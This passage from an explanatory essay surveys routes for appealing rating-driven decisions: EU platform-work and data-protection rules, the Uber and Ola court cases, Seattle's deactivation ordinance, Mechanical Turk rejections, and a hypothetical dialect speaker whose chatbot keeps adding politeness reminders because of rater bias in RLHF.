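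| Chatbot training | Any user, informally | A reply | The company, through a feedback button | Nothing guaranteed |

### Workers who lose their accounts

The most detailed of these routes comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. As Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) explains, workers can ask a platform to explain a decision that software made or supported, and then to review it. The platform must reply to a review request within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't. It must also try to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, add that only a human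 may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.

Suppose a courier is about to lose her account because of low customer ratings. She could ask how the platform had used the ratings and explain that a broken lift had made her late. The customers wouldn't have to explain anything. The directive makes the platform answer for how it uses their ratings, which is close to Bovens's idea of treating an organisation as a single actor.

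The directive also covers online work, so it could protect some of the people who rate chatbots. If a platform used software to assign and check the work of a rater in Milan, she could probably demand reasons for a suspension. That would make it harder for a company to keep its suspicions secret, the way reviewers on OpenAI's projects have to.

Most EU countries have not yet put these rights into national law, although the deadline was 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready, while eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Stawiska (2026) put the final number at four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The fourth seems to be Lithuania. Haász (2026) notes in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that Hungary was not among the four.

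A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law adopts it, so a courier in Berlin still can't rely on the new right to a review. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistleblowers late.

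Reviews can make a difference to workers. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly 15% of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relied on what workers reported, and Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger protections, so the true rate of mistaken deactivations could be lower.

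### What drivers won from Uber and Ola

Drivers in Europe didn't have to wait for the directive, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies without a separate national law. It generally forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where it allows them, the person can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes all three. In one, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and worked out their average ratings. In another, Uber had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud without any personal contact. In the third, drivers for Ola, a rival company, asked about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how Ola allocated rides.

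Uber said its staff had reviewed the fraud decisions, but the appeal court found these reviews little more than a "purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. If such reviews were enough, a company could meet any appeal requirement by paying someone to approve whatever the software recommended.

The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information drivers needed to understand the decisions, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) explains. That October, the court found that Uber still hadn't complied in a case about two drivers from Portugal and the UK, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

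In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers whose customer reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the low reviews continued. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, says that no human took part in these decisions.

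The violations took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber says it ended the policies years ago and that drivers can now appeal and have a human review their case (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). It has appealed the fine. Rijo reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) that three earlier Dutch fines against the company were also unresolved.

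The case shows how slow this route can be. A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of 171 drivers in 2020, six years before the fine. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers for lost income, which they would have to claim separately. But acting together through an organisation let them start an investigation that few drivers could have forced alone.

The regulator objected to the missing human review and to Uber's failure to inform drivers, not to the passengers' ratings. A reviewer can check whether there was a traffic jam or whether an accusation of fraud is true, but has almost nothing to check when a passenger gives three stars without explanation. A prejudice that lowers ratings by a few hundredths of a star, like the one on the home-services platform, can be detected only by comparing many workers' ratings. A driver could therefore get a thorough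 review and still lose his account because of prejudice.

### Limiting what a rating can do

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, in force since January 2025, bars companies from deactivating a worker solely because of a score based on customers' combined ratings. Companies must normally give the worker 14 days' notice and the records behind the deactivation. If the worker challenges it, the company has 14 days to respond.

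Seattle's ordinance covers delivery and many other kinds of gig work, while a state law covers ride-hailing drivers. Under a similar rule, Thomas Liu could have objected that Uber had removed him for his average rating alone. He wouldn't have needed Uber's figures on drivers' race, which he never obtained.

Such a rule doesn't stop a company from using prejudiced ratings in other ways, such as deciding who gets the best-paid jobs, and a worker may not notice the jobs she isn't offered. Appeals are easiest when a company does something obvious, such as closing an account. But in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a less visible penalty. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, it found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

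### People whose posts disappear

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a different kind of decision, such as removing a post. Suppose a social media platform's filter removes a joke between friends because crowdworkers had labelled similar posts in the same dialect as offensive. The platform must tell the author why it removed the post and whether it used software to decide. She then has at least six months to complain for free. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the platform can't leave it entirely to software.

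If the platform rejects her complaint, she can take it to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body can't force the platform to restore the joke, but she can still go to court. People who report someone else's post can use the same complaints process if the platform leaves the post up. Very small platforms are mostly exempt.

She is in a much better position than a chatbot user, but her complaint is about the removal, not the crowdworkers' labels. The platform could restore her joke without changing the filter, which could then remove a similar one the next day. Complaints also depend on people noticing a mistake and having the time to object. If people complained about one in twenty wrongful removals and won every time, 95% of the mistakes would remain.

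A company could correct more of its filter's mistakes by retraining the filter on successful complaints. These would be unusually informative labels because they come with reasons and someone has reviewed them. But people who complain aren't typical of everyone affected, so the company would also need to check posts by people who didn't complain.

### When a crowdworker's work is rejected

The crowdworkers who label such posts have weaker protection when their own work is judged. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients, called requesters, can reject finished work and not pay for it. The worker can write to the requester, who has 30 days to reverse the rejection. Amazon generally leaves the decision to the requester, so appeals go to the same person who rejected the work.

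Rothschild and colleagues describe requesters who rejected legitimate work in bulk to get more labour without paying for it, and say Amazon was slow to respond. These rejections also lower a worker's approval rate, which many requesters use to decide who can take their tasks.

Suppose a worker has submitted 1,000 tasks and requesters have approved 990 of them, a rate of 99%. One requester then rejects a batch of 50 more. The worker's approval rate falls to 94.3%, and she loses access to tasks that require 95%. To get back to 95%, she needs 150 consecutive approvals from the tasks still open to her.

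Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a website and browser tool that lets workers review requesters, for example on how fairly and promptly they pay. Other workers can read these reviews before they accept a task. Turkopticon can't overturn a rejection, but it can help workers avoid another one, and it gives requesters a reason to treat workers better.

Turkopticon's raters are also largely anonymous. Workers post under pseudonyms because a requester could retaliate by rejecting their work or blocking them, which a chatbot's users can't do to its raters. An unfair review may harm a requester too, though he can still hire people.

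Rothschild and colleagues report that Turkopticon and a similar project, Dynamo, also tried to make platforms take responsibility for protecting workers. The platforms resisted, which left the workers to protect themselves.

### Complaining about a chatbot's manners

Suppose a woman in Dublin speaks a minority dialect in which blunt requests are friendly. When she types "Give us that letter again", a chatbot sends it with a stiff reminder to be polite. When she asks in standard English, it sends the letter without one. Suppose, too, that this happens because raters who didn't know her dialect had preferred replies that corrected a user's tone.

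When a platform suspends a courier, it acts against a particular person on a particular day. The woman has no identifiable decision to appeal, because nobody at the company decided that she was rude. The raters were judging replies to other people's messages, perhaps years earlier.

She also can't see the ratings. The company would probably refuse to show them to her, and it might not have the right to. Lambert notes that data vendors' standard contracts often forbid publishing what the company buys.

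Nobody has a duty to review her complaint. She can click thumbs-down, but the company may record the click as another anonymous rating, with no sign that dialect was the problem. She can also write to customer support, whose staff can apologise but usually can't change the model.

Even if she found a bad label, correcting it would barely change the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the reward model was trained on 1,000 comparisons between responses to blunt requests, and raters preferred the response with the reminder in 600 of them. Under the ideal training described earlier, with a drift penalty of 0.1, the chatbot would include the reminder 98.30% of the time. Removing one of the 600 labels and training again would reduce this to 98.27%. She would have to get 200 of them removed before the chatbot stopped including the reminder more than half the time.

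To remove a label properly, the company would have to retrain the reward model and then repeat the reinforcement learning. Researchers in machine unlearning are looking for ways to remove the influence of specific training data with less computation, but it can be hard to check that the influence is gone. If the company had already used the chatbot's answers to train another model, that model might have learned to give the reminder too.

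The company could help her more by dealing with the pattern. It could ask people who know the dialect to judge the 1,000 comparisons again. It could also tell the model in its standing instructions that a blunt request isn't necessarily rude, as OpenAI used such instructions to limit GPT-4o's flattery.

### Would European law help her?

The GDPR would give the woman in Dublin a right to see much of the personal data the company holds about her. If a contractor had read her conversation and summarised what she seemed to want, she could probably ask for the summary, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. But the raters whose choices caused the reminder were marking a chatbot's answers to other people, so their ratings aren't about her.

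The GDPR's limits on automated decisions probably wouldn't help her either, because a stiff reply doesn't affect her seriously enough. But if an employer used the chatbot to screen job applications and automatically rejected hers because her covering letter seemed rude, she could challenge the employer's decision, though not the ratings behind it.

The EU AI Act similarly gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including ones for hiring, to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main reasons for the decision, but not how raters taught the system to recognise rudeness.

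Even before anyone complains, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they label their data and check it for bias. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training content and keep more detailed records that the EU's AI Office can request. A regulator could therefore question a company about its raters, but users have no right to see those records.

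The woman could complain to a national authority if she thought someone had broken the Act, but she would have to name the rule, and no rule requires a chatbot to understand her dialect. She might instead claim discrimination if the dialect were closely linked to an ethnic group. Like Liu, she would then need evidence held by the company, although she could produce some herself by sending the chatbot matching requests.

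### How much OpenAI has disclosed

A regulator or journalist could ask better questions if companies published more about their raters. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, focusing on how OpenAI chose and instructed its raters. It concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for people with different values to evaluate the finished systems.

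D'Alonzo and colleagues treat RLHF as part survey and part content moderation. A survey researcher has to define the population, show that the questions measure what they are meant to, explain how to combine the answers, and explain how to interpret them. D'Alonzo and colleagues found that RLHF falls short on all four. If a polling company reported that people preferred warm replies, readers would expect to know whom it had asked and what it meant by "warm".

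Raters' judgments help decide what a chatbot may say, but the resulting rules are built into the model, which makes them hard to examine. In content moderation, a social media platform at least has to tell someone which rule their post broke. The chatbot in Dublin has no written rule against blunt requests that the woman could dispute.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal about InstructGPT's raters, including their instructions. A year later, its GPT-4 technical report left out details of the training method and of how OpenAI built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

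*Decoding Alignment* (2025) audited what five leading organisations had published about six families of models, including Claude, Gemini and Llama. It observes that researchers have focused more on alignment techniques than on the values companies choose and the data they use to teach those values.

If the company disclosed that none of its raters knew the dialect, the woman would have a much stronger argument, but still nobody would be obliged to hear it. Disclosure would mainly help people who can put pressure on the company, such as regulators, reporters and large customers.

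### Having a say in the rules

Companies have given the public more influence over general rules than over individual judgments. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and has invited comments on it. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Publishing these documents lets people criticise a rule before it affects them.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

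Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The first model showed less bias in nine social categories and did about as well as the second on language and mathematics. Anthropic later took a principle about disability rights from the exercise and added it to Claude's constitution, so the public had some influence on a real product, though Anthropic decided how much.

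OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of guiding AI, choosing them from nearly 1,000 applications. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge answers to contentious questions, and compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes to it and decided against others.

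Both companies invited people to take part, set the questions and made the final decisions. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about the public's views but had no authority over the companies. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate what most people think, but would include only about five speakers of a dialect used by 0.5% of the population. The woman in Dublin couldn't have joined Anthropic's exercise, and dialect was not one of the nine categories in its bias test.

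*Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar et al., 2026) argues that developers should instead get feedback by working with online communities whose members already share norms and have ways to settle disagreements. ChatGPT's users as a whole wouldn't qualify, and crowdworkers usually wouldn't either, because they work alone on short tasks.

Zent and colleagues propose using a community's existing documents, such as its rules, as a starting point for consulting members. Discussions about real cases would then provide feedback, and developers would watch how the community's understanding of its norms changed. Wikipedia editors, for example, have helped curate data for software that judges the quality of edits, and have helped audit the results. An editor who disagrees with a judgment can dispute it where the people affected will see.

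A forum for speakers of the woman's dialect could do something similar. Members could show the developer which blunt requests are friendly and which are rude, and argue about the difficult ones. She might then get a real response to her complaint, because members would understand the dialect and know how the chatbot had behaved.

Zent and colleagues present this as a proposal and haven't tested whether it produces a better chatbot. They warn that companies may take a community's work without giving much back, and that the people who take part may not represent everyone affected. For example, the most active members of a dialect forum might be enthusiasts who insist on forms that younger speakers no longer use. A community's decisions also can't change a commercial model unless the company agrees to act on them.

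### Why a say doesn't replace an appeal

Voting for a legislature doesn't help someone a court has wrongly convicted. She may fully support the law and only deny that she broke it. The woman in Dublin is in a similar position, because she probably agrees that a chatbot should be polite to everyone. Her complaint is that it isn't polite to her when she uses her dialect, and asking her to help write the rule wouldn't address that.

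An appeal would not help someone who objects to the rule itself. If a company's policy allowed its chatbot to reject religious claims, a reviewer could confirm that a reply about miracles had followed the policy, but a believer who thought the policy wrong would need a say in changing it.

A company could offer the woman an appeal without showing her any ratings or naming any raters. She would submit her blunt request and its equivalent in standard English, and a reviewer would test many similar pairs to see whether the difference was consistent. The company would then have a fixed time to correct the pattern or explain why it wouldn't. An organisation could bring the complaint for a group of speakers, as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme did for Uber's drivers.

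Such a process would work best for complaints that someone can test. It would be less useful for an odd reply that the chatbot never repeats, or for a disagreement about taste. The company would also be judging its own product, as requesters do on Mechanical Turk, unless people could take their complaints to an independent body like those under the Digital Services Act.
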